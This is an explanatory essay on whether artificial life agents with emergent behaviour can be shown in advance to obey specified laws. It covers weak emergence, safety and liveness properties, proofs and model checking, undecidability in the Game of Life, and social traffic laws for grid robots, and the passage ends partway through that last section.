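# Whether artificial life agents with emergent behaviour can be shown in advance to obey specified laws

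## Emergence, laws, and what checking in advance means

Artificial life is a field that studies living systems by building things that behave like them. It took shape in the mid-1980s. *Emergence in artificial life* (Gershenson, 2022) sorts its products into "soft" (computer simulations), "hard" (robots) and "wet" (chemical systems such as protocells, which are droplets with some features of living cells). Many of these systems consist of agents, which are individual creatures, robots or programs that sense some of their surroundings and act on what they sense.

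A small example has a few dozen creatures on a grid of squares, some of which hold food. Each creature senses only the eight squares around it. If one of them holds food, the creature steps there and eats; otherwise it steps in a random direction. Every step uses energy. A creature with no energy left dies, and one with plenty splits in two. These instructions are local rules, meaning that an agent follows them using only what it can sense nearby. A run of the program may well produce crowds and famines, although neither is written into the rules.

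Norman Packard built a richer world of this kind in the late 1980s. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) describes agents whose genes determine how they respond to what they sense, and these genes mutate when the agents reproduce. In one set of experiments, every agent also carried a gene for its own mutation rate. The program set no target for this rate, but over tens of thousands of time steps natural selection drove it down to between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. At step 333,333 of one run, the experimenters scrambled every agent's behavioural genes. Mutation rates rose sharply, then fell again as the population became good at finding food again.

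Suppose someone wants to impose a law on such a world, meaning a condition that every permitted run must satisfy, such as that no two creatures ever stand on the same square. (Bedau also writes of "laws", but means regularities that an observer discovers by watching many runs.) Given the rules and the law, what can anyone know before the program starts about whether the law will hold? Engineers have long had trouble with this question. Winikoff (2012), in *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems*, quotes Lou Mazzucchelli's remark that systems with emergent behaviour are the equivalent of a specification that says "surprise me", and treats the balance between adaptability and predictability as an open problem.

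### What counts as emergent

In its plainest sense, emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interactions of its parts and that nobody wrote into any one part. More detailed definitions differ.

Bedau calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the system's small parts, the rule by which they change, and everything that acts on the system from outside, including its starting arrangement and any chance events, but can be derived only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau contrasts this with cases that have a short cut. In a grid world called Spreading Life, a dead cell comes alive as soon as any neighbour is alive, and live cells never die. One live cell therefore grows into a square that gains a cell on every side at each step. After a million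 steps the square is 2,000,001 cells wide, which can be worked out without running the program. The Game of Life, a grid world with a slightly different rule for birth and death, has no such general short cut, and whether an arbitrary pattern in it ever settles down is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm gives the correct answer for every pattern.

Bedau means this as a claim about which derivations exist, so even an enormously fast calculator would have to go through the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* records the philosopher Wilson's 2013 objection that weak emergence concerns only what people can know. Bedau concedes that derivability comes in degrees. Someone checking whether agents will obey a law can probably leave the dispute open, because a short cut that nobody has found gives no assurance.

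The definition applies to one property at a time. On the feeding grid, the position of the largest crowd at step 10,000 is very likely weakly emergent, but a two-line proof from the movement rule may show that agents never share a square. A world may therefore obey a provable law even when much of its behaviour is unforeseeable, though researchers dispute whether a behaviour with a proof still counts as "emergent".

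Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, worried that the word had become an attention grabber and proposed a test for awarding it, on the model of Turing's test for intelligence. It has three conditions:

- Design: someone builds the system by describing local interactions in one language.
- Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the running system in a second language.
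- Surprise: the two languages differ, and the causal link between them is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

They tried the test on four cases. Simulated wasps that place bricks according to a lookup table pass, because their nests look so much like real ones. Langton's ant, which repaints each cell it lands on and turns left or right according to the colour it found, also passes, because it ends up building an endless repeating "highway". A robot that avoids obstacles and seeks walls will follow a wall, but it fails because anyone who knows the first two behaviours can readily deduce the third. A simulated flock of birds, each steering by three rules about its neighbours, is harder to judge. It would clearly have passed in 1987, but by the time of the test the technique was so common in computer graphics that, they suggest, it might fail.

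Stepney, Polack and Turner, in *Engineering Emergence*, reject surprise as "too subjective a requirement", because a moving pattern in the Game of Life would then be emergent only the first time somebody saw it. They seem right, since a flock does not change when observers get used to it. But they keep the idea of two languages, which is the useful part of the test for checking laws. Designers write local rules in terms of neighbours, squares and turns, while the laws that people care about are often in terms of flocks, crowds and shortages, so somebody has to connect the two. Stepney and colleagues doubt that refinement, the classical mathematical procedure for getting from an abstract specification to a correct program, can do this when the vocabularies are far apart.

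Emergence still has no agreed definition. *Emergence in artificial life* treats it as information that is present at one scale and absent at another, and measures it from 0, where the past is enough to predict the future, to 1, where the only way to learn the future is to observe it. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, nearly reverses Bedau's account by saying that emergence is present when a coarse description predicts well even though it omits most of the detail, as temperature does for a gas. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) attributes the confusion to the number of fields that use the word, each with its own tools. Bedau's account and Rizi's can both fit the same system. In Packard's world, nobody can derive the exact mutation rate at a given step without a simulation, but anyone who has watched enough runs can predict with some confidence the range where it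 will end up.

### From a law to a specification

A program can't check a law written in ordinary words until someone turns it into a specification, which is a law precise enough to determine whether any given run satisfies it. Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, is not precise enough because it doesn't define "injure". *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) supplies the framework for specifications. A run is an infinite sequence of states, each a complete snapshot of the grid. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of such sequences, and a system has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set.

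Temporal logic, a notation for writing such properties, relies heavily on the words "always" and "eventually". On the feeding grid, one law might be that any two creatures are *always* on different squares. Another might be that for every patch of food, some creature *eventually* eats it.

The first is a safety property, a law that something bad never happens. If two creatures share a square at step 412, the breach lies within the first 412 steps and nothing that comes later can undo it. The second is a liveness property, a law that something good eventually happens. If a patch of food has lain untouched for a million steps, a creature may still eat it at the next one. In Alpern and Schneider's symbols, let σ be an infinite run, σᵢ its first i states, α any finite stretch of states and β any infinite continuation:

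- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

They also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a law might require that food eventually appears in the northern half of the grid, which is a liveness property, and that no creature enters that half before then, which is a safety property. Practical Alloy's *Safety, liveness, and fairness* points out that a monitor watching a run can detect a breach of a safety property, but would have to watch for ever to detect a breach of a liveness property.

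Both kinds of law can fail to capture what people want. A safety property cannot require anything to happen, so creatures that never move satisfy the ban on sharing squares. Winikoff describes two problems with "eventually". It can be too weak, when people want "reasonably soon", and too strong, when the goal may turn out to be unreachable, like a delivery that depends on a closed bridge. Adding a deadline of, say, 500 steps fixes the first problem. It also turns the law into a safety property, because food still there at step 501 is an observable breach.

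### Four grounds for a claim

A proof is an argument that covers every run at once. For a safety property, it rests on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For example, if creatures move one at a time, and step and place their young only on empty squares, no move can put two on the same square. So if no two share a square at the start, none ever will, whatever the size of the grid or the number of creatures. But if they all move at once, two creatures on either side of an empty square can both sense that it is empty and both step in, breaking the law even though each followed its local rule. For a liveness property, the prover looks for a quantity that cannot shrink for ever. If a creature gets a step closer to a patch of food with every move, for instance, it must arrive. Proof assistants such as Coq, Isabelle and Lean, which check each line of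 an argument mechanically, could make the verification of agents more flexible, according to *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025). A proof establishes that no run of the model breaks the law, but only under the proof's assumptions, and changing one of them, such as the assumption that creatures move one at a time, can make the proof invalid.

Model checking replaces the argument with an automatic search through every state that a finite model can reach. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis describe it in *Model Checking* as an algorithmic way to determine whether an abstract model satisfies a formula of temporal logic. If the model doesn't satisfy the formula, the search returns a counterexample, which is a run in which the law fails. On the feeding grid with simultaneous moves, the search would soon find the case of the two creatures with the empty square between them.

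The obstacle is state explosion, the exponential growth in the number of joint states as agents are added. Five distinguishable creatures on a ten-by-ten grid have 10 billion possible placements, not counting their energy levels, and a sixth creature raises that to a trillion. The number of possible orders of events also grows rapidly. *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) considers three agents that each carry out a fixed sequence of four actions. Those twelve actions can interleave in about 34,000 ways. With four agents and five actions each, the same calculation gives nearly 12 billion. A completed search is as conclusive as a proof, but only for the model searched. A search over three creatures on a five-by-five grid does not prove that the result holds for four creatures or a larger grid.

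A statistical estimate relies on a sample of runs instead of covering them all. In Bedau's simple example from the Game of Life, one generates many random starting patterns and counts how many soon produce a glider, a five-cell shape that travels across the grid. The fraction that do approximates the probability that a random pattern will. Statistical model checking applies the same idea to a formal specification, with a stated error bound. The number of runs needed depends on the desired precision and hardly at all on the number of possible states, so the method remains usable when there are far too many states to search exhaustively. If no breach occurs in 1,000 independent runs, the checker can claim with 95% confidence that the chance of a breach in one run is below about 0.3%. That claim holds only for runs of the same length, with starting arrangements drawn in the same way. The sample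 can easily miss a rare arrangement that breaks the law every time.

The remaining option is enforcement during the run, which does not require predicting what the creatures will do. A shield is a component that checks each proposed action against the specification and replaces any that would lead to a breach. On the grid, when two creatures propose to enter the same square, the shield would let one move and hold the other in place. The claim made in advance is then about the shield. If the shield works, every action passes through it, and it always has a lawful substitute available, the law holds whatever the creatures attempt. However, the shield restricts the creatures' movement, and a creature that it keeps holding back may never reach its food. Shields suit safety properties much better than liveness properties, because a shield must be able to identify the move that would cause the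 breach.

### The right model and the right law

Verification means checking whether the model obeys the specification. Validation means checking whether the model matches the system it represents, and whether the specification captures what people meant. The terms are often used more loosely, and *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* notes that "verification" of agents can also refer to testing without hard guarantees.

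How much a model can differ from the system it describes depends on the kind of artificial life. In a simulation, the program is the system, so a proof about the actual code leaves little room for a mismatch. A model of a robot or a chemical system can differ from it considerably. Stepney and colleagues worked on a design for artificial platelets, molecular-scale robots that would clump together in a blood vessel to stop bleeding. Engineers can verify a simulation of these platelets by conventional means, but that assurance does not carry over to the real devices, because their behaviour also depends on the physics and chemistry of the devices and the blood, which simulations usually leave out.

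The other half of validation applies even to pure software. Winikoff warns that specifications may be incomplete and that some of the behaviour people want is hard to specify at all. If the designer of the feeding grid banned shared squares to stop creatures from fighting, and the creatures evolved a way to attack from the next square, a proof that they obey the ban would still be correct, but they would still be fighting.

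## Deducing the future of the Game of Life from its rules

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It runs on an unbounded grid of square cells, each of which is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step all the cells change together, according to two rules:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive. Any other live cell dies.
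- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. Any other dead cell stays dead.

The rules involve no chance, so the starting pattern determines everything that follows. For example, a horizontal row of three live cells becomes a column after one step. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, the two end cells have one each and die, and the dead cells directly above and below the middle one have three each and come alive. By the same reasoning, the column turns back into a row one step later. The pattern is therefore a row at every even step, so anyone can work out that it will be a row at step one million without running the game.

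According to Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life*, Conway wanted rules that would let some patterns apparently grow without limit, but would make it hard to prove that any given pattern did so.

A law might forbid a particular arrangement of cells, X, from ever appearing in a run. This is a safety property, since a single appearance of X breaks it permanently. Can anyone deduce from the two rules whether a given starting pattern will obey this law?

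### Gliders as computer parts

The future of a Life pattern can be hard to deduce because the pattern can contain a whole computer, built from small shapes that travel. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, and a slightly larger shape, the lightweight spaceship, moves horizontally or vertically at half a cell per step. A larger pattern, the Gosper glider gun, emits a new glider every 30 steps.

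*GOL in GOL in HOL* (Myreen and Carneiro, 2025) explains how streams of these shapes can carry out logic. At each regular interval, a ship in the stream stands for 1 and a gap stands for 0. Two streams, a and b, can cross so that when two ships meet, both vanish. A ship in stream a gets through only when it meets a gap in stream b, so the output is "a and not b". If a gun fills every slot in stream a, the output is "not b". Negating b in this way before it crosses a gives "a and b". These operations are enough to build any logic circuit, and a closed loop of wire can store a bit.

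The mathematics of what computers can do concerns the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite set of instructions and, unlike an ordinary computer, unlimited memory in the form of a tape. According to LifeWiki's *Paul Rendell*, Rendell built a Turing machine in Life in 2000, extended it in 2010 into a universal one, which can run any program written on its tape, and made a fully universal version in 2011. In his thesis on the project, Rendell describes how the tape consists of two stacks of storage cells, one on each side of the reading head. Other machinery keeps adding storage at the far ends, so the machine never runs out of memory even though its starting pattern is finite.

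### Why no method works for every pattern

In the 1930s Alan Turing asked whether any procedure could examine a program and its input and always determine correctly whether the program would eventually stop. This is the halting problem, and the answer is no. Suppose such a procedure, H, existed. Someone could then use it to write a program, D, that takes the text of any program p and uses H to determine whether p stops when given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, D loops for ever, and if it is no, D stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's answer. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

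The result carries over to Life by what *Emergence Explained* calls a reduction, which means showing that a solution to one problem would also solve another:

1. Take any program and its input.
2. Translate them mechanically into a Life pattern that runs the program.
3. Arrange the pattern so that it produces X when the program stops, and never otherwise.
4. Ask whether the pattern will ever produce X.

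If a Game of Life pattern is built so that its fate depends on whether a program halts, correctly predicting that fate also settles whether the program halts. A method that could do this for every pattern would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such method exists. *Emergence Explained* applies this argument to whether a run ever becomes stable or starts repeating. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the difficulty of games and puzzles, traces a similar proof, about whether a population ever dies out, to the book *Winning Ways*.

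Running the pattern for long enough will reveal X if it ever appears, but no amount of running will establish that it never does. Wolfram illustrates this in *A New Kind of Science* with a different cellular automaton, whose cells have four colours. One starting pattern died out after 36 steps and another after 1,017. For two more, the outcome was still unclear after a million steps.

For any fixed list of true axioms, some patterns obey the law by never producing X, although no proof from those axioms shows it. Suppose instead that every such pattern had a proof. Someone could then run any pattern while checking every possible proof in order of length, and eventually either X would appear or they would find a proof that it never does. This procedure would determine whether any given pattern produces X, which no procedure can do.

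Rice's theorem extends the difficulty beyond halting. *More Really is Different* (2008) states that any non-trivial question about the relation between a Turing machine's inputs and outputs is undecidable, where "non-trivial" means that the answer is yes for some machines and no for others. For instance, no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary machine squares the number it receives.

Langton's 1989 essay *Artificial Life*, which set out the aims of the field, concluded that the only way to find out what some machines will do is to run them. This is true of some machines, but not all. Langton's summary of Rice's theorem is too broad because it covers any non-trivial property of a machine's future behaviour. The difficulty comes from laws with no deadline. A hundred steps of simulation will always show whether a finite pattern has more than fifty live cells at step 100, even though this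 is a non-trivial question about its future.

### Proofs about particular patterns

Undecidability rules out a single method that works for all patterns, but it still allows proofs about a given pattern, such as the three cells in a row, or about a restricted class of patterns. Myreen and Carneiro's main result is a proof, checked with the proof assistant HOL4, about a very elaborate pattern that simulates the Game of Life inside the Game of Life.

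Their pattern covers the plane with identical "mega-cells", each 3,150 by 3,150 cells. Each mega-cell simulates one cell of the Game of Life. A loop stores whether that cell is live, wires carry this value to the eight neighbouring mega-cells, and a circuit counts the live neighbours. A train of spaceships circling the edge acts as a clock, slow enough for the count to finish before the stored value changes.

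Ten million cells are too many to reason about all at once, so Myreen and Carneiro started with single gates. They simulated each gate with unknown inputs, so that a cell could hold an expression such as "live if a and b are both 1" instead of a definite value. After 60 steps the gate returned to the same state, except that every signal inside it had moved one position further on. This invariant shows that the gate will work for ever, whatever its inputs. Another theorem let them join gates whose outputs and inputs match. Finally, they checked all 512 combinations of a cell and its eight neighbours to confirm that the whole circuit computes Conway's rules. The final theorem covers every starting pattern of the simulated game and any number of steps, with each simulated step taking 35,160 real ones. The proof is about 9,500 lines long.

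This assurance depended on the builders using only collisions that leave no debris. The theorem also assumes that mega-cells fill the entire plane, so it does not cover a pattern with even one stray glider added at the start. The proof establishes that the mega-cells simulate Life correctly, but it does not help predict what the simulated patterns will do, because whether the simulated game ever produces X is the original undecidable question.

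### Laws that hold for every pattern

Some laws hold for all patterns. The simplest is that no influence travels faster than one cell per step. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours, a block three cells wide. Its state after two steps depends only on a block five cells wide, and its state after t steps on a block 2t + 1 cells wide. If two starting patterns differ in a single cell, then after t steps they can differ only within t rows and t columns of that cell.

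The proof uses only the fact that Life's rules are local, so it also works for any other rule that depends only on adjacent cells. Myreen and Carneiro rely on a one-step version, in which two patterns each change as they would alone if no cell lies within one cell of both. Because of the speed limit, some questions about an infinite grid can be answered from a finite part of it. For example, whether a given cell will be live at step 500 depends only on the starting state of the 1,001-by-1,001 block centred on it.

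Laws that depend on Life's particular rules are much harder to find. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, remark that decades of study had produced almost no non-trivial theorems limiting its eventual behaviour. They found several by reasoning backwards from a pattern to its possible predecessors. One concerns a pattern they named *kynnös*, a six-by-six block repeated in both directions. If a certain finite patch of *kynnös* is present now, it must have been in the same place one step earlier, so no run can create the patch where it was absent. Whether a given pattern will ever appear is undecidable in general, but for this patch, checking the starting pattern gives the answer.

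Mathematicians have known since 1971 that Life has "orphans", patterns with no possible predecessor. An orphan can be present at the start of a run but never afterwards. Salo and Törmä showed that for every number n there is a pattern that can appear at step n but no later.

In 2026 a further theorem answered a question that they had left open. Gan, Li and Zhu (2026), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, constructed two finite patterns, one a quarter-turn of the other. Each can occur arbitrarily late in some run, but no configuration with arbitrarily long chains of predecessors contains both, however far apart they are. The proof again works backwards in time. If the first pattern is present now, it must also have been present two steps ago, four steps ago, and so on. Its presence at those earlier steps fixes the values of the cells in a vertical strip, which gets four rows longer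 at each end for every four steps further back. The rotated pattern fixes a horizontal strip in the same way. Far enough back, the two strips must cross, and they require different values for a cell where they meet. Gan and colleagues verified two facts about finite patches of cells by computer and proved the rest by hand.

These laws have been proved for every run, but researchers found them by looking for whatever they could prove, rather than by starting with requirements. Someone who starts with a particular law, such as "no glider ever reaches this region", has no reason to expect that it can be proved.

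### Finite grids

All the undecidability results need unlimited space. On a grid of 10 by 10 cells, with everything outside it permanently dead, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Because the number is finite and each pattern has exactly one successor, every run must eventually return to a pattern it has already been through, and from then on it repeats. To find out whether X ever appears, one runs the program until the first repetition. *Game of Life on Graphs* (2021) applies this reasoning to Life on any finite network of cells, and notes that the number of steps can be exponential in the size of the network. (The line between finite and infinite matters for mobile agents too, since some questions about swarms become undecidable when the number of robots has no upper limit.)

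Checking one starting pattern on a small grid is usually quick. Whether any starting pattern ever leads to X is also decidable, since a computer could check them all, but even on a ten-by-ten grid that would take too long to be practical. At a billion patterns per second, it would take about 40 trillion years, and adding one more row of ten cells would multiply that time by 1,024.

Cleverer methods can sometimes avoid the enumeration. Salo and Törmä used SAT solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. They were impressed by how easily these programs answered questions about predecessors that their own solvers could not answer. But complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, gives reasons to doubt that any method will always be fast.

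According to *Playing Games with Algorithms*, deciding whether a population dies out within a bounded region is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. All known methods for such problems can take exponentially long in the worst case. Salo and Törmä proved that it is at least as hard to decide whether the surroundings of one finite pattern can be filled in so that another eventually takes its place. Even working one step backwards is difficult. *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* (Salo and Törmä, 2023) proves that recognising orphans, which are patterns with no possible predecessor, is coNP-complete, so a fast general method would also solve a large family of other problems that have no known fast solution. It also proves that whether a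 pattern repeating over the whole infinite plane has a predecessor is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

Prediction over a fixed number of steps is easier, because simulation always works. It is less clear whether a much faster method exists. *Freezing, Bounded-Change and Convergent Cellular Automata* (2019) cites results that short-term prediction is P-complete for "life without death", a variant in which live cells never die, and for the one-dimensional automaton rule 110. A computer can solve a P-complete problem in polynomial time, but as far as anyone knows, even a huge number of processors working in parallel could not solve it dramatically faster.

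A designer who is free to change the rules can make prediction easier. *Simplified Game of Life* (Chatterjee, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues, 2020) separates two causes of death that Conway's rules combine. In both of its versions, a dead cell needs at least a certain number of live neighbours to come alive. If live cells die only from having too few live neighbours, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether one configuration will lead to another, but if they die only from having too many, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Removing death by overcrowding therefore makes long-term prediction tractable, but it also removes the behaviour that overcrowding makes possible.

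### Predicting at a larger scale

Stephen Wolfram proposed that many automata are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method of finding their state after t steps is much more efficient than running them for t steps. The idea is close to Bedau's concept of weak emergence. It overlaps with undecidability, but it also applies to questions about what happens within a fixed number of steps, which are always decidable. Wolfram based his proposal on numerical experiments and offered it as a hypothesis about most automata that look random or complicated. He argued that irreducible systems are abundant in nature.

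Israeli and Goldenfeld replied in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that physicists seldom want to know every detail. They can predict the pressure of a gas, for example, without tracking each molecule. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether an automaton that is unpredictable cell by cell might be predictable at a coarser level, and they required the coarse description to be exactly right.

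They worked mainly with the simplest automata there are. The cells form a single row, each is black or white, and a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two immediate neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three colours, and a rule assigns an outcome to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the row into groups of N cells, and work out how a group changes over N steps, given its own contents and those of the groups on either side.
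2. Choose a projection, which is a way of replacing the contents of each group with a single symbol, so that some information disappears.
3. Check whether the symbols follow a rule of their own. Running the original automaton for N steps and then projecting must always give the same result as projecting first and running the new rule for one step.

If the last check fails for any possible contents, they discard that projection and try another.

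Rule 146 is a cellular automaton whose behaviour seems random, but a law about its future can still be proved. Israeli and Goldenfeld took groups of three cells and marked a group black only if all three cells were black. The marks follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so black regions shrink steadily from both ends. This happens because three adjacent black cells can arise only from five adjacent black cells one step earlier, which is easy to confirm from the table for rule 146. A solid black stretch of three or more cells can therefore never form where there was none, in any run.

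They found coarse descriptions of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals, and they suspected that more computing power would produce descriptions for these too. Rule 184 is a simple model of cars on a single-lane road. Grouping its cells in pairs gave a three-symbol description that broadly distinguishes empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

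The results are less informative for automata known to be undecidable. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, and Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced it to a predictable rule, but only to rule 0, in which every cell turns white after one step. They marked a group of cells black if it contained a certain five-cell sequence that has no predecessor. The coarse description predicts only that this sequence never appears after the start, and they call the result trivial. The same method should work for Life, which also has patterns with no predecessor, called orphans.

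Albert and Culik designed a 14-state automaton to imitate any other. Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced it to a four-state automaton in which nothing ever changes. The reduced version represents three kinds of persistent structure and omits everything more complicated. However, Albert and Culik left some entries in the rule table blank, and the reduction depends on filling them so that cells stay the same.

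This work shows that a system can be unpredictable in detail and still obey exact, provable laws at a larger scale. It does not refute Wolfram, who had already allowed that irreducible systems can contain pockets of reducibility. The method is weaker for someone who wants to impose a law, because, as Israeli and Goldenfeld stress, the automaton determines which projections are valid and people can choose only among those. A law about traffic jams, for example, can be checked this way only if the jams survive the projection.

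### Open-ended evolution and undecidability

Artificial life researchers often want open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and often more complex forms. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) proves that, under certain definitions, a system with open-ended evolution must be undecidable. Under those definitions, a designer who insisted on complete predictability would have to give up open-ended evolution.

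The theorem is about deterministic systems for which a program can compute the state at any time t. Its definitions use descriptive complexity, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that does so given y as input.

- A state M is *adapted* to an environment E if K(E|M) ≤ ε for some fixed ε. In other words, a short program can reconstruct the environment from the state, much as a well-adapted animal's body reflects the conditions it lives in.
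- A system *converges weakly* if it is adapted at infinitely many times, δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on. It may lose its adaptation in between, as the environment changes.
- Evolution is *open-ended*, for a given measure of complexity C, if for every state there is another in the run that is more complex.
- Evolution is *strongly* open-ended if, in addition, complexity never falls far below a level it has already reached. Formally, C(nᵢ) ≤ C(nⱼ) + γ(j) whenever state nⱼ comes after state nᵢ, where the permitted drop γ must grow more slowly than the complexity itself.

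The weaker form of open-endedness is too easy to achieve. A program that counts upwards has it under many measures, because large numbers generally take longer to describe. But such a program also keeps returning to very simple numbers, such as a one followed by a million zeros, and strong open-endedness is meant to exclude these returns to simplicity.

The choice of C also matters. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues use three measures, all of which treat random strings as simple because they contain no structure. Sophistication, the easiest to explain, splits a near-shortest description of an object into a program that captures the object's structure and remaining data that has none, then counts only the program's length. Coarse sophistication is a more robust variant, and busy beaver logical depth is based on how long a near-shortest program takes to produce the object.

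The theorem is that if a weakly converging system shows strong open-ended evolution under these measures, no program can compute the times at which it is adapted. If a program could calculate the time δᵢ from the number i, the adapted state at that time would have a two-part description, made up of a fixed program and the number i. Most large numbers have digits with no pattern, so for most values of i all the structure would be in the fixed program. Sophistication would then keep returning to a very low level, growing no faster than the logarithm of the logarithm of i, which contradicts strong open-endedness. A corollary implies that no program can correctly list even an infinite subset of the adaptation times.

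The theorem assumes infinitely many possible states, so it does not strictly apply to any world that runs in a fixed amount of memory. Such a world must eventually repeat itself, like Life on a finite grid, although the repetition may be too far off to matter in practice. The theorem also covers only the three measures. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that it holds for every adequate measure of complexity, and they note that Charles Bennett's original version of logical depth may cause difficulties. Their one example of strong open-ended evolution is adapted from a model by Gregory Chaitin, and running it would require a solution to the halting problem, so they give no example of a program that satisfies the theorem's conditions.

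Even where the theorem makes the timing of adaptation undecidable, some other laws can still be proved. Suppose someone adds one cell to a strongly open-ended world, and that cell starts dead and no rule can change it. The law that this cell stays dead has a one-line proof, and the rest of the world evolves exactly as before. The speed limit of one cell per step would also hold in any world whose rules depend only on adjacent cells. The theorem is much more likely to rule out proofs of laws about what the evolved organisms will be good at, and when. Whether creativity always reduces control is a wider dispute, which also arises for programs that rewrite their own code.

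## Designing traffic laws for robots on a grid

Mathematicians studying the Game of Life start with its rules and look for laws that follow from them. A robot designer can instead decide what must never happen and then choose rules that prevent it. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) had in mind a Stanford project to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. No single person could plan for every encounter between so many programs. The robots could negotiate whenever they got in each other's way, but they might then have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz suggested rules like traffic laws, which every programmer would know beforehand and could count on the others to follow.

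They call a set of such rules a social law. It forbids certain actions in certain states, such as moving left on a particular row, and leaves everything else to the programmer. A social law restricts what each robot may do, whereas the laws discussed so far are conditions on a whole run, such as that no two robots ever collide. The designer has to find a social law that guarantees those conditions.

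### Traffic on a small grid

The robots move on an n-by-n grid. At each step, all robots simultaneously either move to an adjacent square or stay where they are. Two robots collide if they are on the same square. From time to time a robot receives a destination, and the designer wants every robot to be able to reach any square.

Suppose first that the robots cannot sense one another. Shoham and Tennenholtz's simplest traffic law makes every robot follow a single loop through all the squares without ever stopping. On a four-by-four grid, the loop visits the squares in this order and then returns from 16 to 1:

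| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 | 15 |
| 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |

Every robot advances one square per step, so the gap between any two never changes, and robots that start on different squares never meet. Each robot also passes through every square within 15 steps. But the law fixes every move, so the programmer has nothing left to decide, and a robot on square 2 has to go all the way round to reach square 1, right beside it. On a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, the same trip would take 999,999 steps.

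Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, describe a freer law, which is a variant of another one from the 1995 paper. Robots travel left along the top row, down the left-hand column, right along the bottom row, and up out of the bottom right-hand corner. In the second column from the left, between the top and bottom rows, they must go up. On every remaining square they may go either up or left. A different numbering of the squares shows why they never collide:

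| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 10 | 11 | 0 |

Every lawful move takes a robot to a square with the next number up, or from 11 back to 0. Two robots that start on different numbers will therefore always be on different numbers, and can never share a square. All the robots start on the border, where the twelve squares have twelve different numbers, so up to twelve robots can move safely even if they cannot see each other. The proof does not depend on which routes the robots take, so it also covers programs that nobody has written yet.

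A robot now has six routes from the bottom right-hand corner to the top left. The longest trip on this grid takes 13 steps, only two fewer than 15, but the difference grows with the size of the grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz show that under their version no trip on an n by n grid takes more than 4n steps, which is 4,000 on the 1,000 by 1,000 grid.

If robots can see the squares next to them, other laws become possible. The most elaborate one in the 1995 paper lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, with neighbouring streets running in opposite directions. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. Inside each block, robots enter at a fixed point, wait for a fixed time and then follow paths of a fixed length, so a robot that entered earlier always stays ahead of one that entered later. The law works when the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of n. A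 trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes about t + 2n, plus an amount that becomes negligible on large grids. With n = 1,000, a trip of 1,000 steps takes roughly 3,000. Robots spend much of the extra time waiting and can switch off their engines while they do, so long trips use almost no extra energy. If robots can restart quickly after a stop, the designer can drop the waiting period, which makes the delays much shorter.

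All these proofs assume that a robot always moves in the direction it chooses. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, studied grids on which moves sometimes fail and the robot slips to a different square. They measured how much of its solo expected reward an agent keeps when every agent obeys the law and plans as if it were alone. When two agents had to swap opposite corners, a clockwise-only law preserved all of this reward if moves never failed, but no law they tried on that grid guaranteed as much once moves could fail. In a second version, agents could choose to move slowly, which never failed but carried twice the penalty per step. Adding a law that made everyone move slowly restored the full guarantee. This left agents better off on short grids, but on longer ones they would have done better to risk the occasional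 collision.

### The difficulty of finding a useful law

For the general problem, Shoham and Tennenholtz consider agents that each have N possible states. The designer designates some of these as focal states, which an agent might start from or want to reach. A plan specifies the agent's action in every state, and it is legal if it never uses a forbidden action. A social law is *useful* if, for any two focal states, there is a legal plan that is guaranteed to take the agent from the first to the second, whatever the other agents lawfully do. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz add safety goals, such as avoiding collisions, which must hold for every combination of lawful behaviour.

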